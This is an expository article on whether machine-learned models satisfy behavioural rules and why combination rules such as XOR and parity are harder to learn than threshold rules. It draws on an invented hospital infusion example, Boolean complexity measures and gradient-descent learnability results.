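# Can learned models satisfy behavioural rules, and which rules are hardest?

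## What does it mean for a learned model to satisfy a behavioural rule?

Machine learning is a way of building a computer program from examples instead of writing out its steps by hand. The resulting program, called a learned model, takes in some quantities and returns an output such as a price, a diagnosis or a yes/no decision. People who deploy a model usually want good answers on average. In medicine, aviation and finance, they often also want the model never to do certain things. A model of disease risk should not put a patient's ten-year risk below the same patient's five-year risk, and a driving model should not accelerate towards a car ten metres ahead.

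Statements like these are behavioural rules, or rules for short. A rule has a condition on the input and a demand on the output, and the output must meet the demand whenever the input meets the condition. Some rules are much harder than others for a model to learn and for anyone to check. To see why, we need to know how a model acquires its behaviour and what counts as satisfying a rule.

### A model, its features and three rules

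In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to check orders for a sedative infusion, and the model outputs either "approve" or "refuse". A feature is an input quantity that a model receives or computes. This model receives five: the dose in mg per hour, whether kidney function is low, whether a second sedative is running, the pump's unit setting (milligrams or micrograms) and the order's unit setting. The hospital wants the model to satisfy three rules.

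- Rule A: refuse any dose above 10 mg per hour.
- Rule B: refuse a dose above 4 mg per hour when kidney function is low and a second sedative is running.
- Rule C: refuse when the pump's unit setting differs from the order's.

Rule A is a threshold rule because its condition is that a single feature is above a cut-off. Rules B and C are multi-feature rules. Rule B's condition is a conjunction, which holds only when all its parts hold. Rule C's condition is an exclusive or (XOR), which holds when exactly one of the two settings is "micrograms". XOR is the two-feature case of parity, a condition that depends on whether the number of true yes/no features is odd or even.

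Engineers write rules in much the same form. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) test image models against rules that follow the template "if precondition, then the model shall postcondition". One of these, from the Virginia traffic code, is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the driving model shall not accelerate. They stress that satisfying such a rule is necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour. Likewise, a hospital model that refuses every order satisfies Rules A, B and C but is useless.

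### Fitting examples and obeying rules

The hospital does not write its rules into the model. It collects past orders, each with a label (the decision that a pharmacist recorded at the time), and runs a training procedure on them. A model contains adjustable numbers, and each setting of those numbers gives a different function from features to output. Training is a search among these functions for one that agrees with the labels. In the textbook version, which Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls empirical risk minimisation, the search looks for the function *h* with the smallest share of mistakes on the *m* training records:

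$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

Here *x*ᵢ stands for the features of record *i* and *y*ᵢ for its label, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the output and label disagree and 0 otherwise.

The formula has no term for a rule, so hospital policy affects the model only through its influence on the labels. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) contrasts this with ordinary software, where developers refine a requirement until a programmer can turn it unambiguously into code. In machine learning, the requirements are implicit in the training data.

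The formula also gives every record the same weight, so breaking a rule that seldom applies barely lowers the score. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records, the unit settings differ in 40 of them, and nothing else about those 40 orders warrants refusal. A model that ignores both settings and gets everything else right is 99.6% accurate, yet it breaks Rule C every time the rule applies.

Whether a model follows a rule must therefore be measured separately from its error rate. The violation rate is the share of inputs meeting a rule's condition for which the model's output breaks the rule. In the case above, the error rate is 0.4% and the violation rate for Rule C is 100%.

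Gaps of this kind occur in real models. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues used records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict each patient's risk of diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. Risk over a longer period cannot be lower than over a shorter one, but nothing in the training enforced this. Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) and random forests (an average of many decision trees) each broke this rule at least once for about 20% of patients. For neural networks and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, the figure was over 99%. Violations had no simple relationship to accuracy, and the model with the lowest score at five years had the fewest.

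*Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in models that predict family relationships. CompGCN, a neural network, ranked the correct answers higher than UniKER, a hybrid of neural network and logical rules, but it averaged 426 contradictions per strict rule against UniKER's 62.5. The gap varied by rule. One rule was that if X is Y's brother and Y is Z's sister, then X is Z's brother. In one run, CompGCN broke it in 1,160 of 4,626 cases (25%) and UniKER in 35 of 3,158 (about 1%). On a rule about aunts, CompGCN did better, with a violation rate of roughly 1% against UniKER's 3%. It therefore makes little sense to call a model obedient or disobedient without specifying the rule.

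### Three standards of satisfaction

The claim that a model satisfies a rule may mean any of three things, which differ greatly in strength. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) distinguishes testing, probabilistic guarantees and worst-case guarantees.

The weakest claim is that the model obeys the rule on the test data, a set of records that the hospital kept out of training. This claim covers only those records, so if none of them contains an order with mismatched units, the model passes Rule C trivially. One remedy is to build inputs that meet the rule's condition. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this a stress test, and Mozumder and colleagues ran one by using an image generator to produce such pictures for each rule. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits with 99.49% test accuracy. One rule required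 it to label very thick sevens as sevens, and the classifier broke that rule noticeably more often than the other five they tried for digits, where about 97% of the generated images passed.

A stronger claim is that the violation rate on future inputs is very probably low. This is an inference from a sample, and a clean sample supports less than people tend to expect. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent qualifying inputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest rate that the sample fails to exclude with 95% confidence:

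$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a study of automated evaluation, found no false admissions among 20 components, which left an upper limit of 13.9% on the false admission rate, while zero in 54 left a limit of 5.4%. If the hospital saw no violations in 40 orders with mismatched units, the violation rate could still be as high as 7%. To lower that limit to one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 such orders without a violation.

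Learning theory offers probabilistic guarantees before any test, but they concern error in general. Diochnos defines a learning procedure as "probably approximately correct" if, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the draw of training records, it returns a function whose error rate on inputs from the same source is below *ε*. Suppose that the correct decisions obey the rule, so that every violation is an error, and that the rule's condition holds for a share *q* of inputs. The violation rate among those inputs is then below *ε*/*q*. With 1% error and a rule that applies to 0.4% of orders, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 1.

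Both kinds of probabilistic claim also assume that future inputs come from the same source as the sample. Diochnos notes that a function can have zero error on inputs from one source and still be wrong on inputs that source never produces. If the hospital's ordering software blocked mismatched units before they reached the model, the model could have a flawless record without having learned Rule C, and nobody would find out until an update removed the block.

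The strongest claim is that the rule holds on every possible input. Testing a sample of inputs cannot establish this, so researchers use formal verification, which either proves that a stated region of inputs contains no violation or finds a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual contest for tools that do this. One set of tasks, from Collins Aerospace, contains if-then rules much like Rule A: given certain ranges of sensor readings, a network's estimate of a component's remaining life must fall in an expected range. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. Tools may run out of time because exact verification of the common types of network is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows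 an algorithm that is fast in every case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification becomes difficult in practice for networks of more than a few million neurons.

A proof that covers every possible input may still not hold when the network runs on a computer, because computers round numbers and the network may behave slightly differently than it does in the proof. The contest's organisers used to accept counterexamples that met a condition only within a small tolerance, but they realised that two tools could then give contradictory answers and both count as right. For 2026 they required the input to meet the condition exactly.

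Whether a model satisfies a rule also depends on which inputs are possible. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system satisfies a requirement only relative to stated assumptions about its surroundings. It therefore separates valid failures, which occur under those assumptions, from spurious ones, which occur outside them. In its example, an automatic brake that misses a pedestrian in extreme fog may reveal that nobody had specified whether the system should operate in fog. The hospital would likewise have to specify whether a missing kidney reading is an admissible input. Some conditions are hard to define in terms of inputs. "Dose above 10" can be written down exactly, but "a vehicle in the same lane" doesn't correspond to any simple set of pixel values.

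### Four causes of a broken rule

Suppose now that the hospital finds violations. There are four causes to keep apart.

The model may be unable to represent the rule, meaning that no setting of its adjustable numbers gives a function that obeys the rule and still makes sensible decisions elsewhere. Theorists speak of realizability when the available functions do include the correct one. Take a model that adds up a score for each feature and refuses when the total passes a cut-off. It cannot handle Rule C, however many records it is trained on. If "micrograms" on either setting alone pushes the total past the cut-off, then "micrograms" on both, which is an acceptable match, pushes it further still. How expressive a model must be depends on the rule's complexity, which people measure in several ways.

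Or a suitable function may be available, but training does not find it. The diabetes predictions above look like a case of this. No correct record can contradict the rule, since a patient who has diabetes by year three has it by year four, and each model could have predicted rising risks. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They trained an XGBoost model on 68,345 prostate-cancer patients to predict ten-year survival. Its predictions rose and fell erratically as tumour stage and other features increased, although the clinicians they surveyed said that increases in these features should only lower survival. They then trained a second model of the same type with the expected direction built in for nine features. Both models scored 0.77 on AUC, a measure of ranking in which 0.5 is chance and 1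 is perfect. It seems that the erratic model did not fit the data better than the well-behaved one, and that nothing in ordinary training steered it towards the well-behaved one. This is usually called underspecification. The researchers add that noise and selection bias in the records may have contributed.

The labels may be noisy, meaning that some are recorded wrongly, as when a clerk logs "approved" for an order that the pharmacist refused. Giunchiglia and colleagues mention a public dataset of road scenes whose labels mark some vehicles as both approaching and moving away, which must be a mistake. Errors may fall at random or be concentrated in some kinds of case, such as orders from the night shift. Random errors do less harm. Diochnos explains that if each label flips with the same probability, below one half, the better function still scores better on average, so enough records can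 make up for the errors. More records can't be relied on to make up for errors concentrated in the cases where a rule applies.

Finally, the data may conflict with the rule, meaning that they break it even when the labels are correct and plentiful. This would happen if pharmacists rightly approved 12 mg per hour for patients with a high tolerance, contradicting Rule A.

When a rule conflicts with the data, the rule may be wrong or the data may lack a feature. Delplanque and colleagues included a deliberately faulty rule for their family data, that if Y is X's son then X is Y's father. The data contradicted it in 46.7% of cases because X may be Y's mother. Banks and Ashmore illustrate a missing feature with a drone that must detect its own landing from its sensors. A very smooth landing on a wet surface may produce the same readings as flight, with low acceleration and a falsely high altitude,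 yet be correctly labelled "landing". Any rule that ties those readings to "in the air" will conflict with such records until someone adds a sensor that distinguishes the two situations.

The violation rate alone does not distinguish these causes. If the hospital's model breaks Rule B on 8% of the orders it covers, the model may be too simple, the combination may be too rare in the training data, the night-shift labels may be wrong, or the pharmacists may be right to make exceptions. More than one of these may be true. Separating noise from conflict takes further tests, which are worthwhile because the remedies differ. A richer model won't correct bad labels, and cleaning the labels won't help when good pharmacists have sound reasons to break the rule.

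## What makes one rule more complex than another?

How a rule's features determine the answer matters more to its complexity than how many features it has. Rule B combines three features and Rule C only two. Yet a model that adds up a score for each feature can follow Rule B exactly, but cannot follow Rule C without refusing acceptable orders.

A rule's complexity can be measured in several ways, which sometimes give conflicting results. All of them treat the rule's condition as a function of the input that returns "yes" when the rule applies and "no" otherwise.

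### Weighted sums and their limit

A halfspace, or linear threshold function, gives each feature *x*ᵢ a weight *w*ᵢ and returns "yes" when the weighted sum exceeds a cut-off *θ*:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > \theta$$

A threshold rule is a halfspace with one nonzero weight. Rule B is also a halfspace if we treat "dose above 4" as a yes/no feature. Each of the rule's three parts adds 1 to a score when it holds, and the rule requires refusal when the score exceeds 2.5.

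A halfspace over a hundred features is still easy to learn if the labels are correct, as Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. Each labelled record gives one linear inequality in the unknown weights. For example, if the pharmacist approved an order with a dose of 3, normal kidneys and a second sedative running, then 3*w*₁ + 0*w*₂ + 1*w*₃ ≤ *θ*. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of such inequalities, finds weights that fit every record in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The number of records needed also grows slowly. It depends on the size of the largest set of inputs that halfspaces can label in every possible way, which is *n* + 1 for *n* features, or 101 for a hundred.

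This method fails on XOR of two features because, as Rule C showed, no suitable weights exist. Of the 16 possible yes/no functions of two features, only XOR and its opposite ("the settings match") are not halfspaces.

The obstacle disappears if the model gets the product of the two settings as an extra feature. Let *x*₁ be 1 when the pump is set to micrograms and 0 otherwise, and let *x*₂ do the same for the order. Then *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ equals 1 when the settings differ and 0 when they match. A condition that compares a polynomial with a cut-off is called a polynomial threshold function, and its degree is the largest number of features multiplied together in any one term. Minsky and Papert proved in the 1960s that parity over *n* features needs degree *n*. Servedio's survey *On PAC learning algorithms for rich Boolean function classes* adds that parity and its opposite are the only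 functions of *n* features that need degree *n*. High degree is a problem because the number of possible terms grows quickly. A hundred yes/no features give 5,050 terms up to degree two and 166,750 up to degree three.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the number of relevant features. A feature is relevant if flipping it changes the answer on at least one input. Writing *x*^⊕i for the input *x* with feature *i* flipped, the count is

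$$r(f) = \#\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \text{ for some } x\,\}$$

The hospital's model receives five features, but only one of them is relevant to Rule A.

The second measure is the Fourier degree. It is easiest to define if we write "yes" as −1 and "no" as +1, for the features and the answer alike, as O'Donnell (2021) does in his textbook on yes/no functions. Every such function then equals exactly one weighted sum of products of features:

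$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat{f}(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

Here *S* runs over all subsets of the features, including the empty one. Each product is the parity of the features in *S*, and its coefficient is the share of inputs on which *f* agrees with that parity minus the share on which it disagrees. The Fourier degree is the size of the largest subset with a nonzero coefficient. The squared coefficients add up to 1, so we can treat each square as a weight. Let *W*ₖ be the total weight on subsets of size *k*.

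The third is average sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function at one input is the number of features whose flip, one at a time, would change the answer there. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ inputs:

$$AS(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} \#\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\} = \sum_{k} k\,W_k$$

O'Donnell proves the second equality, which ties this measure to the previous one: average sensitivity is the average degree of the Fourier weight.

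The fourth is description length, the length of the shortest expression for the function in some chosen language *L*:

$$D_L(f) = \min\{\,\text{length}(\varphi) : \varphi \text{ is an expression in } L \text{ that computes } f\,\}$$

One possible language for writing rules uses formulas built from AND, OR and NOT, where a formula's length is the number of times it mentions a feature. The choice of language can change a rule's measured complexity a good deal.

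### Three yes/no features, worked through

The table below shows four functions of three yes/no features: the first feature alone, AND (all three hold), majority (at least two hold) and parity (an odd number hold). The number in brackets is the function's sensitivity at that input.

| Features that hold | First feature | AND | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no (1) | no (0) | no (0) | no (3) |
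| 1 | yes (1) | no (0) | no (2) | yes (3) |
| 2 | no (1) | no (0) | no (2) | yes (3) |
| 3 | no (1) | no (0) | no (2) | yes (3) |
| 1 and 2 | yes (1) | no (1) | yes (2) | no (3) |
| 1 and 3 | yes (1) | no (1) | yes (2) | no (3) |
| 2 and 3 | no (1) | no (1) | yes (2) | no (3) |
| all | yes (1) | yes (3) | yes (0) | yes (3) |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |

The Fourier expansions of the first feature and of parity are just *x*₁ and *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. The other two are

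$$\text{AND} = \tfrac34 + \tfrac14(x_1+x_2+x_3) - \tfrac14(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3) + \tfrac14x_1x_2x_3$$

$$\text{Majority} = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3) - \tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$$

Squaring the coefficients gives the weights in the next table. For AND, the average degree is 1 × 3/16 + 2 × 3/16 + 3 × 1/16 = 0.75, which matches the count of flips.

| Measure | First feature | AND | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
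| Relevant features | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fourier degree | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight at degrees 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 9/16, 3/16, 3/16, 1/16 | 0, 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Feature mentions in a short AND/OR/NOT formula | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Halfspace? | yes | yes | yes | no |

The number of relevant features and the Fourier degree are both 3 for AND, majority and parity on three features, so neither measure distinguishes them. The rules differ in how their Fourier weight is distributed across degrees. AND has some weight on each individual feature, and its output matches the first feature on five of the eight inputs. Majority matches it on six. Parity matches it on four, which is chance level. Parity has no weight below degree three, so knowing any two of the features gives no information about its output.

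The gap in average sensitivity between parity and AND widens with more features. Over *n* features, parity has an average sensitivity of *n*, while AND has *n* × 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is about 0.02 for ten features. AND scores so low because it is nearly always false; with ten features, it holds on one input in 1,024. AND is therefore simple by these measures, but a set of records may contain few cases where it holds. Parity holds on half of all inputs, so its cases are common, but the rule itself is complex.

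Average sensitivity can hide large differences between inputs. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) also considers the maximum and minimum sensitivity over inputs. For three-feature AND, these are 3 and 0. The maximum occurs only at the input where all three features are true, which is the input that matters most to anyone enforcing the rule, and there AND is as sensitive as parity.

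Average sensitivity also limits which rules a weighted sum can compute. O'Donnell shows that majority has the highest average sensitivity of any function in which switching a feature to "yes" never turns the answer to "no". Every halfspace has this property once we swap "yes" and "no" for the features with negative weights, and the swap leaves average sensitivity unchanged. Majority over *n* features has an average sensitivity of about 0.8√*n*, so no halfspace over 101 features can exceed about 8, while parity reaches 101. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) restates a more general theorem that the average sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions of any fixed degree grows at most slightly faster than √*n*.

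High average sensitivity shows that a rule is not a halfspace, but low average sensitivity doesn't show that it is one. Suppose a rule applies when two unit settings differ and eight other conditions all hold. Its average sensitivity is only about 0.04, but no weighted sum of the ten features can express it because it contains an XOR.

Description length ranks parity differently again. The formula for three-feature parity mentions features ten times if the language has only AND, OR and NOT, but three times if the language includes XOR. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out, a parity is easy to describe once we know which features it involves. This has a consequence for the amount of data. Servedio gives a standard bound: if the correct function belongs to a finite family *H*, then

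$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

correctly labelled records are enough for any function in *H* that fits them all to have, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, an error rate of at most *ε*. A hundred features allow 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions (each feature may appear, appear negated or be absent) but only 2¹⁰⁰ parities. With *ε* = 1% and *δ* = 5%, the bound is about 11,300 records for conjunctions and 7,200 for parities.

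Both families have fast learning procedures. The one for conjunctions starts with every feature and its negation as requirements, then deletes each requirement that some "yes" record fails to meet. The one for parities treats each record as an equation in arithmetic modulo 2 and solves the system. Both require knowing in advance which kind of function to look for, which a hospital training a general-purpose model usually doesn't know. Zhao notes that the parity procedure also breaks down when each label has a constant chance of being wrong, and that the known algorithm for that case takes almost exponential time in the number of features.

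### Where Rules A, B and C fall

Rule A is a single yes/no feature, "dose above 10", and has an average sensitivity of 1. Rule B is an AND of three features and has an average sensitivity of 0.75. Rule C is the parity of two features. Its average sensitivity is 2, the highest possible for two features, while no halfspace on two features exceeds 1. All of Rule C's Fourier weight is at degree two. Rules A and B are therefore similar in complexity, and Rule C is more complex than either, although it has fewer features than Rule B.

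This ranking applies to models that refuse only when they should. A model could achieve a violation rate of zero on Rule C with a simple halfspace by refusing whenever either setting is "micrograms". But it would wrongly refuse every order in which both settings are "micrograms", which is a quarter of the orders if all four combinations are equally common.

The last condition matters because Fourier weight and average sensitivity, as defined above, treat all inputs as equally likely. Zhao stresses that changing the distribution of inputs can change which functions count as simple. Suppose each setting were "micrograms" in only 10% of orders, independently of the other. The settings would then differ in 18% of orders, and OR, the over-cautious halfspace, would give the same answer as XOR in 99%.

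Features may also depend on one another. Flipping "dose above 4" to "no" while leaving "dose above 10" at "yes" produces an impossible order, so flips should be limited to those that produce possible inputs.

These calculations are short for a single rule with a few yes/no features, and become infeasible only when we want to classify every possible function. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) used Fourier degree and average sensitivity together as a proxy for complexity, and sorted all of the about 4.3 billion functions of five features by these two measures. Six features give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions, which is too many for the same approach.

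### When smaller formulas were harder

An older experiment gives a reason not to put all rules on a single scale. *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks* (Tavares, Avelar and colleagues, 2020) tested whether small neural networks could learn 110,000 random formulas over 10 to 100 yes/no features. Each formula was an AND of many clauses, and each clause was an OR of three features or their negations. The number of clauses per feature varied, and formulas with relatively few were called "underconstrained". For each formula, networks were trained to distinguish inputs that satisfied it, with a target of 500, from random inputs that did not. A formula counted as learned only if a network reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples.

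Surprisingly, short formulas over few features were the hardest to learn. The networks learned none of the 10-feature formulas perfectly. In a separate test, a somewhat larger network perfectly learned all 13 formulas from an existing benchmark, the biggest of which had 486,193 features. Underconstrained formulas were harder to learn than those with more clauses.

Tavares and colleagues suggest that small formulas may be harder because fewer inputs satisfy them. Some arithmetic supports this. A random clause rules out one input in eight. At the middle setting for 10 features, a formula had 55 clauses, so on average fewer than one of the 1,024 possible inputs satisfies it. At 100 features, a formula had 431 clauses, but on average about 130,000 inputs satisfy it. A network may therefore be trained on only a few distinct "yes" cases of a small formula, then tested on one that wasn't in its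 training data. Conjunctions pose the same difficulty, since a long AND of clauses is seldom true.

The suggestion does not explain the other result, because underconstrained formulas have more satisfying inputs, not fewer. They are also shorter, so description length would predict the opposite result too. The study leaves the question open.

The success on large formulas may also be less impressive than it looks. The "no" examples were random inputs, and a random input to one of the 100-feature formulas breaks about 54 of its 431 clauses. Inputs that break only one clause would almost never appear in training or testing. A network could therefore score 100% by separating satisfying inputs from those that break many clauses, without computing the formula, and still be wrong on inputs that break only one.

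### Continuous inputs and rules in words

Real inputs include quantities such as dose and blood pressure. For these, a feature is still relevant if changing it can change the answer, and a halfspace still compares a weighted sum with a cut-off. The Fourier expansion has a close counterpart for bell-shaped (Gaussian) inputs, which uses a family of polynomials suited to them.

Average sensitivity is more awkward, because there is no obvious way to flip a dose of 7.3. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, discuss two replacements. Geometric influence adds up how steeply the output changes with each feature, on average. It suits smooth functions better than hard cut-offs, whose output jumps at one point and is flat everywhere else. Noise stability, which they prefer, disturbs all the features at once and checks how well the new output agrees with the old:

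$$\text{Stab}_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)f(Y)], \qquad Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

Here *X* is a random Gaussian input, *Z* is independent Gaussian noise, and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original input remains.

Suppose each of 101 yes/no features has a 1% chance of being recorded wrongly. A single-feature rule then gives a different answer 1% of the time, a majority rule about 6% of the time, and parity over all the features more than 40% of the time.

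*Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds, for both yes/no and Gaussian inputs, on conditions of the form "at least *k* of these *m* cut-offs (halfspaces) hold", such as "at least two of these five limits are exceeded". If *k* is at most half of *m*, the chance that noise of strength *δ* changes the answer is at most proportional to *k*√(*δ* log(*m*/*k*)). An AND of *m* cut-offs behaves like the case *k* = 1, because it fails when at least one cut-off fails. Adding more parts to a rule like Rule B therefore raises its noise sensitivity very slowly, if at all. Requiring some middling number of parts can raise it much more. The paper also shows that, for some conditions, the size of the boundary between "yes" and "no" inputs grows in proportion to *k*.

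Rules written in words, such as "do not give advice that could endanger the patient", have no fixed list of features to flip. Replacing the words of a request one at a time would measure the model more than the rule. In a similar test, Haris and colleagues estimated how much each token (a word or piece of a word) influenced three language models in passages of 256 tokens. Only five to ten tokens had a large influence, and the first and last had the most. This pattern reflects how those models read text, and would be much the same whatever rule they were following.

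Description length is the measure of complexity that transfers best to behavioural rules, since a written rule is already a description. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) gave language models labelled examples of unknown numerical concepts and found that they did better on concepts with shorter definitions in a small language of logical and arithmetical operations. Length could be measured there because the language was fixed beforehand. It is much harder to measure in English, where one word can stand for a great deal. "Refuse unsafe orders" is three words long, but a pharmacist would need many pages to spell it out in terms of doses, kidney function and drug interactions.

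## Why do models learn threshold rules more easily than rules about combinations?

A threshold rule produces a trend in the data that a model can learn from a single feature. If pharmacists refuse every dose above 10 mg per hour, the share of refusals rises with the dose, and a model that has learned only this trend is already more accurate than one that hasn't. A rule about a combination may offer little or no such gain. Under an XOR or a longer parity, each feature alone may be useless for predicting the label, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust the model. Under a conjunction such as Rule B, each feature helps predict the label, but so few records meet the whole condition that a model loses almost no accuracy by ignoring the rule.

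### What gradient descent responds to

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training procedure works out how the average error would change if each adjustable number *w* changed slightly, and then moves every number a little in the direction that reduces the error. For the squared error ½(*y* − *f*(*x*))², where *f*(*x*) is the output and *y* the label, the move in *w* is proportional to

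$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - f(x))\,g_w(x)\right], \qquad g_w(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w}$$

The label affects a training step only through the average of *y* × *g*_w(*x*), which measures how well the label correlates with a function determined by the model's current parameters, *w*. If this average is zero for every *w*, the step is the same whatever the rule is.

Parity makes it zero for a great many functions. As before, write "yes" as −1 and "no" as +1, so that the parity of the features in a set *S* is their product. Let *g* be any function that ignores at least one of those features, say *x*ⱼ. Now pair each input with the input that differs from it only in *x*ⱼ. Both give the same value of *g* but opposite parities, so their contributions cancel. If all inputs are equally likely, everything cancels:

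$$\mathbb{E}\Big[g(x)\prod_{i \in S} x_i\Big] = 0 \quad \text{whenever } g \text{ ignores some feature in } S$$

A function of fewer than *k* features ignores at least one feature of any *k*-feature parity, so its correlation with that parity is zero. On a three-feature parity, a model that has found two of the features therefore does no better than one that has found none.

By contrast, a label that copies one feature has a correlation of 1 with that feature. The AND of three features has a correlation of ¼ with each of them, as its Fourier expansion showed, so training can pick up each of the three separately.

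Without such hints, a learner has to try whole sets of features. With 50 features there are 50 single features, 19,600 sets of three and 2,118,760 sets of five. For sets of three, 25 correctly labelled records are almost certainly enough to identify the right one. Each record rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so after 25 the chance that any wrong triple still fits is below one in a thousand. A program that checked every triple, or solved the equations modulo 2, would find the right one quickly, but gradient descent does neither.

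### How networks find small parities anyway

The cancellation is exact only for functions that leave out at least one relevant feature. A neuron (a network unit that applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs) starts with small random weights on all 50 features, so it leaves none out and a weak signal remains.

The gradient for the weight on feature *i* involves the label times *x*ᵢ. This product is a parity of the other *k* − 1 relevant features if *i* is one of the *k* relevant features, because *x*ᵢ² = 1, and a parity of *k* + 1 features if *i* is irrelevant. A typical neuron correlates more with the shorter parity, so the relevant weights get slightly larger updates. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, put the initial gradient signal at roughly *d*^(−(*k*−1)/2) for relevant features and *d*^(−(*k*+1)/2) for irrelevant ones, where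 *d* is the total number of features. For three relevant features out of 50, that is about 0.02 against 0.0004.

An average over *m* records is typically off by about 1/√*m*, so it takes about 2,500 records to detect a correlation of 0.02. This agrees with their estimate that training takes *d*^max(*k*−1, 1) steps, each on one fresh record. The table gives the estimates for 50 features, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

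| Features in the parity | Possible sets | Initial signal | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 0.14 | 50 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 0.02 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | 0.0004 | 6,250,000 |

By this estimate, Rule C, which uses two features, is about as hard for a neural network to learn as a single-feature rule, even though no weighted sum can express it. The difficulty starts to rise steeply at three features.

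Researchers had seen networks learn small parities before this explanation existed. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four features out of 10, 20 or 30. For every design and problem size, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate, though a few designs did so only with large enough batches. In most training curves, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time, then rose abruptly.

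Barak and colleagues concluded that training had been strengthening the relevant weights all along, without any effect on accuracy. If the network had been searching at random, some runs should have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. Runs from the same starting weights also took similar times, even when they saw different records. For an idealised network, they proved that the error stays at 49% or more for nearly the whole of training. A flat accuracy curve is therefore poor evidence that a model will never learn such a rule. The rough power law behind the step counts also got worse at larger sizes in their experiments, so the table may be optimistic when there are many features.

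Finding a parity can also take a much larger network than storing one. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, point out that a network needs only about *k* neurons to compute a known parity of *k* features, however many other features there are. Their idealised learner can discover an unknown parity only when the number of records times the number of distinct neurons reaches about *d*^(*k*−1), where *d* is the total number of features. For four features out of 100, that product is a million, again leaving out constants, so the learner would need 10,000 records with 100 distinct neurons, or 1,000 records with 1,000.

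### Limits on any method that works with averages

Gradient descent belongs to a wider class of methods called statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm never looks at individual records. It asks for the average of some function over the data and gets an answer that is accurate to within a tolerance *τ*. The standard lower bound appears in the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020). If a family contains *D* functions that are almost uncorrelated with one another, an algorithm that can learn every function in it needs at least

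$$\frac{D\tau^2 - 1}{2}$$

queries. The reason is easiest to see for queries that ask how strongly the label correlates with some function. The squares of that function's correlations with the *D* candidates add up to at most 1, so at most 1/*τ*² of the candidates can have a correlation as large as *τ*. For all the others "zero" is an acceptable answer, and an answer of zero therefore rules out at most 1/*τ*² candidates.

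Parities are the natural example because any two different parities have zero correlation. Averages over 10,000 records correspond to a tolerance of about 0.01. At that tolerance, the bound is less than one query for parities of three features out of 50, and about 105 queries for parities of five. Neither is an obstacle, since one step of gradient descent makes a query for every adjustable number in the model. The bound becomes far too large to reach when the parity may involve any number of features. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ parities, and the bound is about 6 × 10²⁵ queries, or 6 × 10¹⁹ steps for a model with a million adjustable numbers.

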